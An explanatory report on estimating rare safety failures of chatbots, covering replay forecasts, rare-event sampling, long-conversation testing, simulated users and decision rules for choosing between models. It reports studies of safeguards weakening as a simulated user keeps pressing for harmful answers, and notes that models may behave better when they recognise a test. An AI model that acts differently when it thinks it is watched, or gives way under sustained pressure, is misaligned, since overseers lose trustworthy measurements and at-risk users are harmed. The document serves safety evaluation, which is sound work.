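For emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm, the previous rate was closer to the actual rate than the forecast was. The 92% success rate doesn't apply to any of these categories, because the Challenging Prompts comparison leaves out the first two and the self-harm rate never changed by as much as a factor of 1.5.

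The emotional reliance forecast is the most worrying. A reviewer would have expected the rate to stay about the same or fall slightly, but it rose to two and a half times its old level. Over a billion replies, that is 321,000 flagged instead of the predicted 106,000.

Chance could explain the two smaller forecast errors. The sample contained about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations. If the team replayed one message from each, the mental health forecast is based on about six flagged replies and the self-harm forecast on about eleven. The 95% ranges for these counts are about 1.1 to 6.5 and 2.7 to 9.8 per 100,000, and each includes the live rate for its category. For emotional reliance, about 21 flagged replies give a range of 6.5 to 16 per 100,000, far below the live rate of 32.1.

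Something else must have contributed to that miss, and the replay software is one of several possible causes. To isolate its effect, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and compared the result with its live rate. They concluded that with a perfectly faithful replay, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The emotional reliance forecast was off by a factor of 3.0, so the software probably accounts for at least a small part of that error. The forecasts were also too low in 8 of the 11 disallowed-content categories, which suggests a general bias.

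The traffic may have changed too. The replayed conversations came from December and January, and the live ones from the second half of March. By then, people seeking companionship from a chatbot may have accounted for more of the traffic. Rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although OpenAI was also adjusting the models' instructions during that time. Williams and colleagues now think that replaying only the most recent conversations might have worked better.

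Grading errors are another possible explanation. The same graders labelled the forecast and the live traffic, so a constant rate of false flags would raise both figures equally. But if GPT-5.4's live conversations contained more affectionate role-play than the forecast's, for example, the graders might have flagged more harmless replies in the live traffic. At rates this low, a few extra false flags per 100,000 replies would noticeably change the comparison.

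A provider can reduce a constant bias by replaying the old model too and comparing the two replays. For self-harm, the replayed rate was 6.2 for GPT-5.2 and 5.5 for GPT-5.4. Comparing these rates correctly predicts a fall, whereas comparing the 5.5 with GPT-5.2's live rate wrongly predicts a rise. Multiplying the 5.5 by GPT-5.2's ratio of live to replayed failures gives about 4.4, closer to GPT-5.4's actual rate of 3.7. But among the nine forecasts for which the paper tabulates the necessary rates, this adjustment improves four, leaves one unchanged and makes four worse, so a provider should check it against earlier releases before relying on it.

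### What one replayed reply leaves out

In a replay, the new model responds to a conversation in which the old model wrote the earlier replies. This matters if one bad reply makes the next more likely, as Akpinar and colleagues found in the delusion logs.

A simple model shows the effect. Let $r_{\text{old}}$ and $r_{\text{new}}$ be the two models' live failure rates. Suppose that the new model fails with probability $b$ if the previous reply was a failure, whichever model wrote it, and with a much smaller probability $a$ otherwise. For rare failures, the live rate and the forecast $f$ are approximately

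$$r_{\text{new}}\approx a+b\,r_{\text{new}},\qquad f\approx a+b\,r_{\text{old}},$$

and eliminating $a$ gives

$$f-r_{\text{old}}\approx(1-b)\,(r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}}).$$

So the replay predicts only a fraction $1-b$ of the change. Suppose an update doubles the failure rate for heavy users on the fictional platform from 5 to 10 per 100,000 replies, and half of all failures lead straight to another. The replay would forecast a rate of 7.5. It would also understate an improvement, because the new model would be continuing conversations that already contain the old model's failures.

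This effect can't fully explain the miss on emotional reliance, because it would place the forecast between the two live rates, and the actual forecast was below both.

Users also adapt to a new model. If it is warmer, they may confide in it more and stay longer, but a replay uses the messages they wrote to the old model, so it can't predict how many replies each person will receive. An evaluator who multiplies the forecast failure rate per reply by last month's usage could underestimate the risk per person even if the rate is right.

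The obvious improvement is to simulate several turns, with another model playing the user. Williams and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments and "did not find meaningful improvements" in their estimates, but they don't report the details. Many of their 20 categories, such as lying about a tool, can show up fully in a single reply, so an average over all of them might hide a better estimate for emotional reliance. An unrealistic simulated user could also introduce as much error as the extra turns remove. The result is a reason not to assume that longer simulations are better, but it is weak evidence about harm that builds up slowly. OpenAI still lists multi-turn simulation as a possible improvement.

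The team excluded some conversations, such as temporary chats and those with attachments, from both the replay and the live comparison, so the check after release can't reveal errors caused by leaving them out. If people in crisis mostly use temporary chats, the forecast could match the measured live rate even though both are far too low.

### The detection limit

A replay can only find failures that are common enough to appear in the sample. Before seeing the live GPT-5.4 data, Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new type of misbehavior would have to be for their audit after release to find it reliably. They assumed that the audit would notice any type with at least ten cases in the sample, and that there were at most ten new types. To keep the total chance of missing one below 5%, they allowed each type a 0.5% chance of falling short of ten cases:

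$$\Pr[\text{Binomial}(N,\theta)<10]\le\frac{0.05}{10}.$$

With $N$ at about 700,000 replies, the smallest rate $\theta$ that satisfies this is 2.86 per 100,000. At that rate the sample would contain 20 cases on average. This is twice the number required, which allows for chance variation in the actual count.

On the fictional platform, the overall rate of serious failures is about 0.9 per 100,000 replies, which is below the limit, but the rate for heavy users is 5 per 100,000, which is above it. The same number of replies therefore gives very different results depending on whose messages the provider replays.

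| 700,000 replayed messages from | Expected failures | Chance of at least ten | Expected failures if heavy users' rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 6.5 | 12% | 12.4 |
| Heavy users only | 35 | over 99.9% | 70 |

The last column matters most when deciding whether to release the model. A replay of everyone's messages with 6.5 expected failures could produce 12 by chance, so a reviewer might not notice that the new model was twice as dangerous for heavy users. In a replay of heavy users' messages, the same change would raise expected failures from 35 to 70, which would be hard to miss. To expect 20 failures, the provider would need to replay about 400,000 messages from heavy users or 2.2 million from everyone.

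These figures assume that failures are independent. If a few people accounted for most of them, the count would vary more. The graders also need a very low false positive rate. If they wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, they would add about 70 false cases to the 35 real ones, though people could check all 105 in a day or two.

The limit applies to discovering a type of failure that nobody was looking for. Measuring a known type is easier, and OpenAI's summary gives a lower floor of 1 in 200,000 messages (0.5 per 100,000) for that. The platform's overall rate is above this floor, but an estimate based on six or seven cases would be very rough. The ten-case assumption is also largely untested, since the main evidence for the audit's sensitivity is that it would have caught calculator hacking, a relatively common behavior.

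Williams and colleagues propose stratified sampling as a next step. For a chatbot with a heavy-use tail, that would mean replaying a larger share of heavy users' messages, then weighting the results to match those users' actual share of traffic. The provider would have to record whether each message came from a heavy user before removing the account details, because nobody could tell afterwards. Oversampling still wouldn't help with failures that depend on a new feature, because no old conversation contains a request that uses it.

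### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A language model generates text partly at random, so it can answer the same message safely a thousand times and then fail. If $Q(c)$ is the chance that the model fails when it replies to conversation $c$, the overall failure rate is the average of $Q(c)$ over all conversations. A low rate, such as 5 per 100,000, could come from rare inputs, where one conversation in 20,000 always produces a failure, or from rare outputs, where every conversation has a 1 in 20,000 chance of producing one.

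A failure can be rare because few inputs trigger it or because the model rarely produces it on any input. A replay with one reply per conversation can't distinguish these cases, since it finds the same number of failures on average in both. The evaluator can distinguish them by rerunning each conversation that failed, perhaps 100 times. The model will fail every time if the input triggers the failure, but almost never if the failure was a rare output. A provider can train a classifier to recognize dangerous inputs, but if any conversation can go wrong, the provider has to check the replies or change the model.

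For measuring the overall rate, new conversations are more useful than repeated replies. If the evaluator replays $n$ conversations and generates $k$ replies to each, the variance of the estimated rate is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Q)}{n}+\frac{E[Q(1-Q)]}{nk}.$$

For a fixed total of $nk$ replies, this is smallest when $k$ is 1. Repeated replies are worthwhile when the evaluator cares about particular messages, such as one that preceded a known incident.

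### Estimating rare replies to a fixed message

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing one reply per request can miss harmful answers. The study gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's single most predictable answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when the model generated 10,000 answers to each, at least one was harmful for 74%.

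Generating 10,000 answers to every message takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, drawing answers from an altered, less safe version of the model and reweighting them. To make this version, they measure the average difference between the model's internal activity on unsafe and safe examples, then add it to the model's activity as it writes. If the altered model is too different from the original, a few answers get enormous weights and the estimate becomes unstable. They limit this by blending the two models' word probabilities, or by letting the altered model write only the first few words. With 1,000 answers per message, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. Across their tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

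They also found that small changes in wording can greatly change the risk. One model had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. For the worst of 25 rewordings, none designed as an attack, the chance was 19%. A precise estimate for one message may therefore be a poor guide to the risk when someone asks the same thing in different words.

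Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate how often rare outputs occur without altering the model. Their method starts many answers at once and pauses at intervals to make more copies of those that look likely to matter and keep fewer of the rest. Suppose there are 1,000 unfinished answers, each with a weight of 0.001, and ten of them look as if they might turn harmful. The method could replace those ten, which have a combined weight of 0.01, with 500 copies weighing 0.00002 each, and replace the other 990 with 500 copies weighing 0.00198 each. The model then continues all 1,000. At the end, the total weight of the harmful answers is the estimated probability of a harmful answer. This estimate is correct on average however the method sorts the unfinished answers, but bad sorting makes it imprecise.

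The gains were modest. In a test where a small story-writing model produced something toxic about once in 80,000 attempts, the best version was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. It sorted answers first by the model's internal activity and later by a toxicity score. Sorting by the score throughout was less than half as efficient as ordinary sampling, and sorting at random was less than a fifth as efficient. Even the best version's estimates varied from run to run by more than the rate being estimated.

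In the same test, estimates from Angell and colleagues' method varied more than ordinary sampling's would have, so its tenfold saving doesn't carry over to every task. Liu and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, but the result is a good reason to try both methods on a known rate before trusting either.

The weighted method has a more practical advantage for a provider that expects to revise what counts as a serious failure. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition of toxicity and reused their old samples, the best versions of the weighted method were off by 1–2%. The altered-model method's estimate was 58% too low because that method had concentrated on answers that met the old definition.

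### Extrapolating from the worst messages

Any test set is tiny compared with live traffic, so the most dangerous message that users ever send will probably not be in it. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tackles this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of messages whose failure chance $Q$ is at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent messages exceeds $\tau$ is

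$$1-F(\tau)^n.$$

Suppose one message in 10,000 has a failure chance above 1%. A test set of 1,000 messages has only about a 10% chance of including one, but 100,000 live messages will almost certainly include several. The evaluator usually doesn't know how common such messages are, so the method estimates their frequency from the pattern of the highest risks in the test set.

According to Angell and colleagues, Jones and colleagues avoided repeated sampling by using the probability of one fixed harmful answer in place of $Q$. A harmful answer can be worded in many other ways, so Angell and colleagues substituted their own estimates of $Q$. Using 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests, they accurately predicted the worst risks in the remaining 70%. This was an easy test, because rewordings of the same 309 requests were in both groups and the second group was only about twice as large as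 the first. A provider would have to extrapolate from thousands of messages to billions. A heavy user's messages also aren't independent, since someone who sends one dangerous message is likely to send another.

All these methods estimate the risk of a single reply. Angell and colleagues outline an extension to whole conversations, in which a simulated user responds to the altered model and the evaluator multiplies the correction ratios for all the model's replies, but this would multiply the errors too. If each ratio typically differed from 1 by only 20%, and the differences were independent, the product over a 40-reply conversation would typically be off by a factor of about 3.5. The ratios for real replies would probably vary much more. A few long conversations would then dominate the estimate, and heavy users encounter most of their failures in long conversations.

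## Testing long and high-risk conversations on purpose

A replay generates one reply per conversation, so it can't show how a new model behaves over the next forty replies. Some dangerous situations are also too rare for any sample of practical size. Suppose 20 suicidal teenagers on the fictional platform are each several hundred messages into a thread this week. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would have about a 5% chance of including one of those threads. Even a reviewer who read a tenth of all heavy-user conversations would see only about two of them. Evaluators have to stage such conversations to learn how the model treats these users.

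Staging conversations also makes models easier to compare. If an old model fails in 20% of a set of hard conversations and a new one in 10%, about 200 conversations per model give an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Among heavy users' live conversations, about 1 in 500 contains a failure, and an 80% chance of detecting the same halving would take about 23,500 conversations per model.

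But the 20% depends on which conversations the evaluator chose to stage, so it is not a failure rate in real use. Another evaluator's set might give 2% or 60% for the same model.

### Designing the conversation

The user's messages in a test can come from a fixed script or from another language model that plays the user. A script gives every model the same messages but can't react to the replies. If the model persuades the user to call her sister, the next scripted message may carry on as if nothing had happened. A simulated user reacts to what the model says. For the tests of Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), policy experts described each user's persona, aims and tactics, and an older Claude model wrote the messages. With a simulated user, however, the models being tested no longer face the same conversation. If one of them calms the user early on, its later replies are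 easier to get right.

The length of a test conversation depends mostly on cost. Morrin and colleagues note that newer multi-turn tests tend to use five turns, which people can label reliably, while harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. A model normally processes the whole conversation again before each reply, so ten times as many replies require about a hundred times as much processing unless the software stores its earlier work. Morrin and colleagues suggest calibrating the short tests against periodic long ones.

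Many heavy users also start many new chats, like the person in the case logs with 527 conversations. A test that imitates this person needs many separate chats, and the evaluator must decide what information carries over between them. Memory could help if it records that the user was suicidal yesterday, or do harm if it records yesterday's delusion as fact. Running the same cases with memory on and off would show which effect is larger. OpenAI ran a similar comparison for GPT-6 Astra, testing hard conversations about self-harm and violence with and without safety signals from the user's other chats.

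The evaluator also chooses whether to test the product people use or the programming interface (API) through which outside software reaches the model. Graders can judge each reply or the whole conversation.

### Whether safeguards weaken with length

Companies have known for years that chatbots can behave worse in long conversations. After a journalist's long session with Microsoft's Bing chatbot went wrong in 2023, Microsoft acknowledged that longer conversations were more likely to stray from the intended tone, and temporarily capped their length. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. OpenAI explained that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later.

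That October, OpenAI reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a new set of long conversations it had selected because models were likely to fail on them. Morrin and colleagues say the accompanying chart shows a 40-turn test. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the number of earlier messages rose, while the October version was more stable.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that further updates had improved safe responses in long single conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate chats, where safety summaries supply the context, the gains of 39% and 52% were for GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. The company found that users did not meaningfully prefer everyday replies with or without the summaries.

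OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so "improved by 50%" could mean several things. If the share of safe responses rose by half, it was at most 67% before, since a share can't exceed 100%. If it rose by 50 percentage points, it was at most 50% before. If unsafe responses fell by half, the starting share of safe responses could have been 96%. Under either of the first two readings, the earlier model failed at least a third of the May cases, although OpenAI had reported over 95% reliability on the October set. The May cases were probably much harder. Many of them tested whether the model detected that earlier messages had changed the meaning of a later request.

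Risk adds up over a long conversation, as it does over a heavy user's week, even if the model is just as careful at the end as at the start. A higher failure rate in long conversations therefore doesn't by itself show that safeguards weaken. They weaken only if the chance that the next reply fails, given that every earlier reply was safe, rises as the conversation goes on.

In figures from late 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single requests involving clear risk and behaved appropriately in 86% of multi-turn test conversations. The lower multi-turn score is not evidence that the safeguards weakened. Morrin and colleagues infer that the multi-turn tests had 15 turns, and at a constant 1.4% risk of failure per reply, only 81% of 15-reply conversations would be free of failures. The scores don't prove that the safeguards held, either, because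 the two tests used different cases.

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, followed the decline reply by reply. They gave three open models two harmful requests, one for specialized medical advice and one about weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pressing for an answer, and an automatic classifier labeled each reply as safe or unsafe. For short conversations, they generated two alternatives at every turn and followed all the branches up to the sixth reply. For long ones, they sampled 2,500 conversations for each model and request and continued them to the 51st reply. (They give the depths as 11 and 101 because they count both sides' messages.)

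| Safe replies at | Medical advice: reply 1, 6, 51 | Weapons: reply 1, 6, 51 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90%, 46%, 28% | 100%, 55%, 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100%, 43%, 22% | 100%, 61%, 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 85%, 38%, 15% | 100%, 52%, 36% |

On average, the share of safe replies fell by 47 percentage points by the sixth reply and by only 19 more points over the next 45 replies. A test of six replies would have caught most of this decline, which is encouraging for evaluators who can't run long tests. But six replies may not be enough to detect delusions or dependence, which can take weeks to build up.

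Repetition, accumulated requests and the model's own earlier concessions all increased with conversation length, so Salmani and Lewis don't claim that length caused the decline. The classifier generally rated the simulated user's messages as safer later in the conversation, while the model's replies kept getting worse. This suggests that the replies depend on the conversation history as well as the latest message, although a mild-looking message can still pursue a harmful aim.

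Their curves also mix conversations that are failing for the first time with ones that failed much earlier. Salmani and Lewis recommend that evaluations consider the time to the first unsafe reply and whether the model recovers after partly giving in. To isolate the effect of length, an evaluator could place the same final request after 0, 20 or 200 harmless messages, and then after equally long conversations in which the user grows more distressed. If the model fails only after the distressed conversations, length alone doesn't explain the failure.

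### Scores on cases chosen for difficulty

OpenAI's best-known improvement is a rise from 27% to 92% on a test of more than 1,000 hard conversations about mental health. OpenAI selected cases that were especially likely to produce bad replies, so that the test would keep showing differences between models. The 27% therefore does not mean that ChatGPT mishandled 73% of all hard conversations about mental health in August 2025.

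| Subject | Test score, August and October GPT-5 | Fall in failures on the test | Estimated fall in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 27%, 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77%, 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50%, 97% | 94% | 80% |

The choice of cases changes the score even for the same models. OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-5 system card reports scores of 87.4% for the August version and 93.3% for the October version on "self-harm/intent". On the suicide and self-harm test, they scored 77% and 91%. Failures fell by 47% on the first test and by 61% on the second.

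Testing only on conversations where an old model failed can also exaggerate progress. Suppose the old model fails at random in 10% of 10,000 conversations, and the evaluator keeps the 1,000 failures. A new model with the same 10% failure rate would score about 90% on this set, while the old model's recorded replies score 0%. Rerunning the old model on the same set corrects the comparison, because it would also score about 90%.

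A subtler bias remains if the models have different weaknesses. If the old model always fails on astrology and the new one always fails on conspiracy theories, a test set built from the old model's failures will be full of astrology conversations, and the new model will get a perfect score. The evaluator can reduce this bias by adding cases that the new model fails, or by choosing cases without looking at how either model answered.

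This bias may affect the newest results too. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI built its main set of hard cases around conversations in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. The company reports that Astra did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all its safety evaluations. It also reports gains on conversations about self-harm and violence where the danger typically isn't clear from any single message, and in all six categories of its tests for users under 18, including emotional reliance. These improvements are probably real, but their size is weak evidence of what ordinary users will notice.

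### The product and the programming interface

Most outside researchers test models through the API because they can automate it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) checked whether this gives the same results as ChatGPT itself. The researchers ran 14 opening messages, on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies, delusions of grandeur and pseudoscience, with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both in ChatGPT and through the API, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns each. The open model Kimi K2 played the user, and research assistants copied its messages into ChatGPT by hand. Two assistants graded every reply for eight behaviors, four good and four bad, and rated their strength from 1 to 3.

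Through the API, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behavior as in the product, and it referred the user to outside help about one-fortieth as often. GPT-5 differed less between the two and was slightly worse in the product. GPT-4o showed about three times as much bad behavior as GPT-5 in the product, but the gap was wider through the API, so an evaluator who used only the API would have overestimated GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4o.

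Even the same API model may change over time. When Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5 through the API in October 2025, good behavior far outweighed bad. Two months earlier, GPT-5 had shown about ten times as much bad behavior as good on an existing benchmark with the same 14 openings. GPT-4o's results barely changed between the two tests, which makes a change in GPT-5 a more likely explanation for the reversal, though a difference in the test set-ups could also explain it.

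The exact ratios are uncertain because there were only 14 conversations per condition and agreement between the graders was moderate (a correlation of 0.41 for individual behaviors). The general result is plausible, though, because the product adds instructions and safeguards that the bare model lacks. For example, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Someone who calls a single model through the API bypasses that routing.

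Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 both through the API and on claude.ai, where it adds its own instructions. The model behaved appropriately throughout 84% of multi-turn conversations about child safety through the API and 100% on claude.ai. The instructions also improved the results for suicide and self-harm. These scores may already be out of date, since the model's successor has its own system card, according to Anthropic's page *Claude Fable 5.2*.

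Evaluators should therefore judge ChatGPT or claude.ai by testing the product itself. Other companies build apps on the API, and users of those apps may not get the same protection. Anyone evaluating one of them has to test it with the app's own instructions and filters.

### Simulated users and real ones

A language model playing a distressed person tends to write complete sentences, stay on the subject and never leave the conversation to sleep. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, the simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then reported being in an ambulance and later at the hospital, apparently typing the whole time. ChatGPT responded encouragingly. A real person would probably have stopped writing several replies earlier.

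Real users can also be harder to understand than simulated ones. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who invented a code of shapes and colors for self-harm, suicidal thoughts and levels of danger, and later used only that code. A safety classifier missed the code, but the chatbot recognized it and offered crisis resources. A test author would be unlikely to think of such a code, and a simulated user would be even less likely to.

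Simulated users may also drift out of character. Salmani and Lewis's simulated users sent messages that looked safer as the conversations went on, so the pressure on the tested model may have changed unintentionally.

An evaluator can check realism by mixing simulated conversations with real ones from users who have consented, and asking readers to tell them apart. If the readers succeed easily, the evaluator can use their reasons to decide what to fix, such as message length, spelling or sudden changes of subject. An evaluator can also have the model continue a real conversation. Anthropic did this in late 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time. But as in a replay, another model wrote the earlier replies, so the test doesn't show whether the new model would have made the same mistakes.

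Models may also behave better when they recognize a test, and GPT-5.2 nearly always recognized conventional ones. An evaluator can ask the model after each staged conversation whether it seemed real, then compare failure rates between the conversations it thought were real and the rest. If the model fails more often in those it thought were real, the overall test score probably overstates its safety.

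Morrin and colleagues point out that fixed test cases lose their value once developers train on them. To address this, OpenAI takes half of the prompts in its tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safeguards) from an attacking model that played no part in training. A test set of mental health conversations similarly needs some that the training team never sees.

### Grading the whole course

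OpenAI's chart of long conversations shows the share of desirable replies, while Anthropic counts a conversation as appropriate only if the model behaves well throughout, so the two scores are not comparable. If 95% of replies were acceptable and failures were independent, only 13% of forty-reply conversations would contain no failure. If failures were clustered in certain conversations, that share would be higher by an unknown amount.

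The timing of referrals also matters. In the product, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred the simulated user to help about equally often, but GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased until near the end. An average over the conversation would hide this difference, although GPT-5's pattern is better for someone who is getting worse.

Morrin and colleagues want evaluators to grade this kind of trajectory instead of the last reply. They point to Psychosis-bench, a set of 12-turn scenarios in which a language model grades the chatbot's replies as the conversation develops. It scores the chatbot's response to delusions from 0 to 2, depending on whether the chatbot grounds the user in reality, perpetuates the delusion or amplifies it. It scores help with harmful plans in a similar way and counts offers of support. An evaluator can then see whether a chatbot stays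 firm, gives way gradually or offers support only once.

Tests should also grade how a conversation ends. Many would give full marks to a model that refuses and breaks off the conversation. Morrin and colleagues caution that in psychotherapy, imposed endings are associated with worse outcomes, and that a sudden disconnection from a crisis line can interrupt a person's recovery. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove any particular chatbot rule is harmful. Still, a grader could distinguish a model that refuses but keeps talking and offers help from one that refuses and ends the conversation.

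Even perfect grading of a transcript doesn't measure the user's state of mind. Two people can write similar messages in very different states, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least. Morrin and colleagues propose asking volunteers after short conversations how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view, and how strongly they want to continue. Such experiments could show which chatbot behaviors increase certainty, but researchers couldn't ethically expose people in crisis to a chatbot they expected to fail.

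### From a test score to a live rate

Stamatis and colleagues compared test scores with live use for Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Several of them, including the lead author, work for Slingshot AI, the company behind it. On one set of self-harm prompts, Ash gave harmful replies 0.4% of the time, rising to 10% after a follow-up message that offered an innocent reason for the request. On 30 questions about suicide, it answered directly 11.3% of the time. (Almost all of those direct answers were to questions that clinicians had rated as medium risk or lower, where answering may be fine.)

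Stamatis and colleagues also sampled 20,000 conversations from live use and had a language model flag suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians read the flagged conversations that Ash's own safety classifier had missed and found real risk in 80. Ash had provided crisis resources in 77 of them. The three in which it had not all involved self-harm without suicidal intent. Three in 20,000 is 0.015%, and the researchers conclude that failure rates on the suicide and self-harm tests were "far higher" than in real use.

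Most of that difference arises because nearly all of the 20,000 conversations involved no self-harm, while every prompt in the self-harm set did. The tests also ran Ash without its safety classifier. The closest live equivalent is the 80 conversations that the classifier missed. Ash failed in 3.75% of them (95% confidence interval about 0.8% to 10.6%), which is similar to its test scores.

The match is still imperfect, because the tests counted harmful content and the live review counted missing crisis resources. A reply that offered a hotline and then said something dangerous would pass the live review. The figure of 3 in 20,000 is also a lower limit, since nobody read the conversations that the language model didn't flag.

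An evaluator can make the comparison fairer by matching test cases to a sample of real traffic. The evaluator divides the conversations in a stratum into types, estimates each type's share $w_k$ from the sample and stages a test for each type. If the model fails in a share $t_k$ of the tests of type $k$, the predicted live rate is

$$\hat r=\sum_k w_k\,t_k.$$

Suppose that 500 of the 50,000 weekly conversations with heavy users on the fictional platform show signs of crisis, and that the model fails in 40% of a set of hard crisis tests. Multiplying the two gives 200 failures, twice the number among all heavy users. But suppose reviewers read 100 of the 500 conversations and find that only 20 resemble the hard tests, because the danger emerges slowly and indirectly. The other 80 are short and explicit, and the model fails in 5% of tests like those. The prediction is then

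$$0.2\times 40\%+0.8\times 5\%=12\%,$$

or about 60 failures. Because the 20% comes from only 100 conversations, the prediction could reasonably be anywhere from 48 to 76, before allowing for error in the tests themselves. It also leaves out the 49,500 conversations without signs of crisis, where the platform's other 40 or so failures would have to be. Nobody can predict those from tests of people in crisis.

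The evaluator should check the prediction against the labeled live sample. If reviewers read 5,000 heavy-user conversations, about 50 will show signs of crisis, and the prediction implies about six failures among them. Finding three or ten would be consistent with the prediction. Finding 30 would mean that the test results did not carry over to live use, perhaps because the simulated users were too easy to help, the test software differed from the product, or the evaluator had grouped dissimilar conversations under one type.

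A new model has no live sample to check against, and OpenAI's October figures suggest that it is risky to assume live failures will fall by the same proportion as test failures. For suicide and self-harm, the test implied that 39% of the old failures would remain, and the estimate for live traffic was 35%. For psychosis and mania, the test implied 11%, but the live estimate was 35%. For emotional reliance, the test implied 6%, but the live estimate was 20%. In those last two areas, the test correctly indicated a large improvement, but about three times as many failures remained in live use as it implied.

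## Reaching a verdict when the groups disagree

Suppose the provider of the fictional platform must choose between two models. Model A, the current one, causes about 10 serious failures a week among light users and 100 among heavy users. Model B fails twice as often per reply with light users and half as often with heavy users. If people use both models in the same way, B causes about 70 failures a week instead of 110, with 20 among light users and 50 among heavy users. B is safer overall but worse for light users, who are 99% of all users.

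| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per million replies, light users | 1 | 2 | A |
| Users for whom this model is the safer one | 990,000 | 10,000 | A |
| Failures a week, all users | 110 | 70 | B |
| Failures per million replies, heavy users | 50 | 25 | B |
| Weekly failures per 1,000 people, worst-off 5% of users | 2.0 | 1.0 | B |

A test of short, ordinary prompts resembles light use, so A would score better on it if the test were large enough to detect such rare failures. But B raises a light user's weekly risk by 1 in 100,000 and lowers a heavy user's by 1 in 200, which is 500 times as much.

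Tests of real models can disagree similarly. When Anthropic tested five Claude models on suicide and self-harm through the API, Claude Mythos 5 had the best score on single requests (99.67% harmless replies) and the worst in multi-turn conversations (54% appropriate). Claude Opus 5 scored 99.28% and 69%. The multi-turn margins of error are 14 and 9 points, so the gap between the two models' multi-turn scores could be due to chance. Even so, someone who looked only at single requests would have picked Mythos 5, which may do worse in multi-turn conversations.

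### Four decision rules

The most familiar rule is to choose the model with the least expected harm. If $n_{gk}$ is the expected number of failures of severity $k$ in group $g$, and $v_{gk}$ is the value weight of each, the total is

$$H=\sum_g\sum_k v_{gk}\,n_{gk}.$$

This assumes that harms add up, so enough mild failures can outweigh a death. Anyone who rejects that has to give deaths an enormous weight or use another rule.

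A provider can instead set a ceiling $\tau_g$ on the failure rate $p_g$ in every group:

$$p_g\le\tau_g\quad\text{for every } g.$$

Under this rule, no gain for one group can make up for a breach in another. The verdict depends on how the ceilings are set. If the ceiling is 30 failures per million replies for every group, A fails and B passes. But if the provider allows each group's rate to rise by at most half from its present level, A passes automatically because it is the model already in service, and B fails because its rate for light users rises too much. A rule against making any group worse therefore protects the current model, however bad it is for heavy users.

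Low ceilings are also hard to verify. By the rule of three, showing that the failure rate for light users is below 2 per million takes 1.5 million replies without a failure. Even A, whose rate is 1 per million, would get through that many without a failure only about 22% of the time.

A third rule is to choose the model with the lowest failure rate in its worst group, $\max_g p_g$. B clearly wins under this rule, with 25 failures per million replies against 50 for A, but failures outside the worst group don't count. A model that failed 25 times per million replies with all users would tie with B, although it would cause nearly 300 failures a week. The result also depends on how the evaluator draws the groups. If 1,000 emotional users account for 98 of A's failures, putting them in their own group raises A's worst rate from 50 per million to 490.

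Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is a compromise between the worst group and the overall average. The evaluator ranks users by risk and averages over the worst-off fraction $q$. If $X$ is a user's expected number of failures a week, and $x_q$ is the level that a fraction $q$ of users reach or exceed, then

$$\text{CVaR}_q=E[X\mid X\ge x_q].$$

When $q$ is 1%, this is the heavy users' average. When $q$ is 100%, it is the average for everyone. For values in between, let $r_H$ and $r_L$ be the weekly risks of a heavy and a light user. The cut-off then falls among light users, who all have the same risk, so the evaluator includes just enough of them to make up the fraction:

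$$\text{CVaR}_q=\frac{0.01\,r_H+(q-0.01)\,r_L}{q}.$$

The calculation has to use each person's risk. If the evaluator instead ranks people by the failures they encountered that week, everyone who encountered one fits inside the worst 1%, and the result is just the week's total failures divided by 10,000.

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) applied CVaR to prompts instead of people. It scored 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts and averaged each model's worst 5% of scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower average harm score than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.45 against 0.46) but a worse tail (3.78 against 3.50). This is the only one of the 55 pairs of models that the two measures rank differently, so the ordinary average would have given almost the same ranking, although the paper argues that averages hide such differences. Each tail score also comes from only about 45 prompts.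 *SHARP* sensibly advises grouping models into tiers when their confidence intervals overlap.

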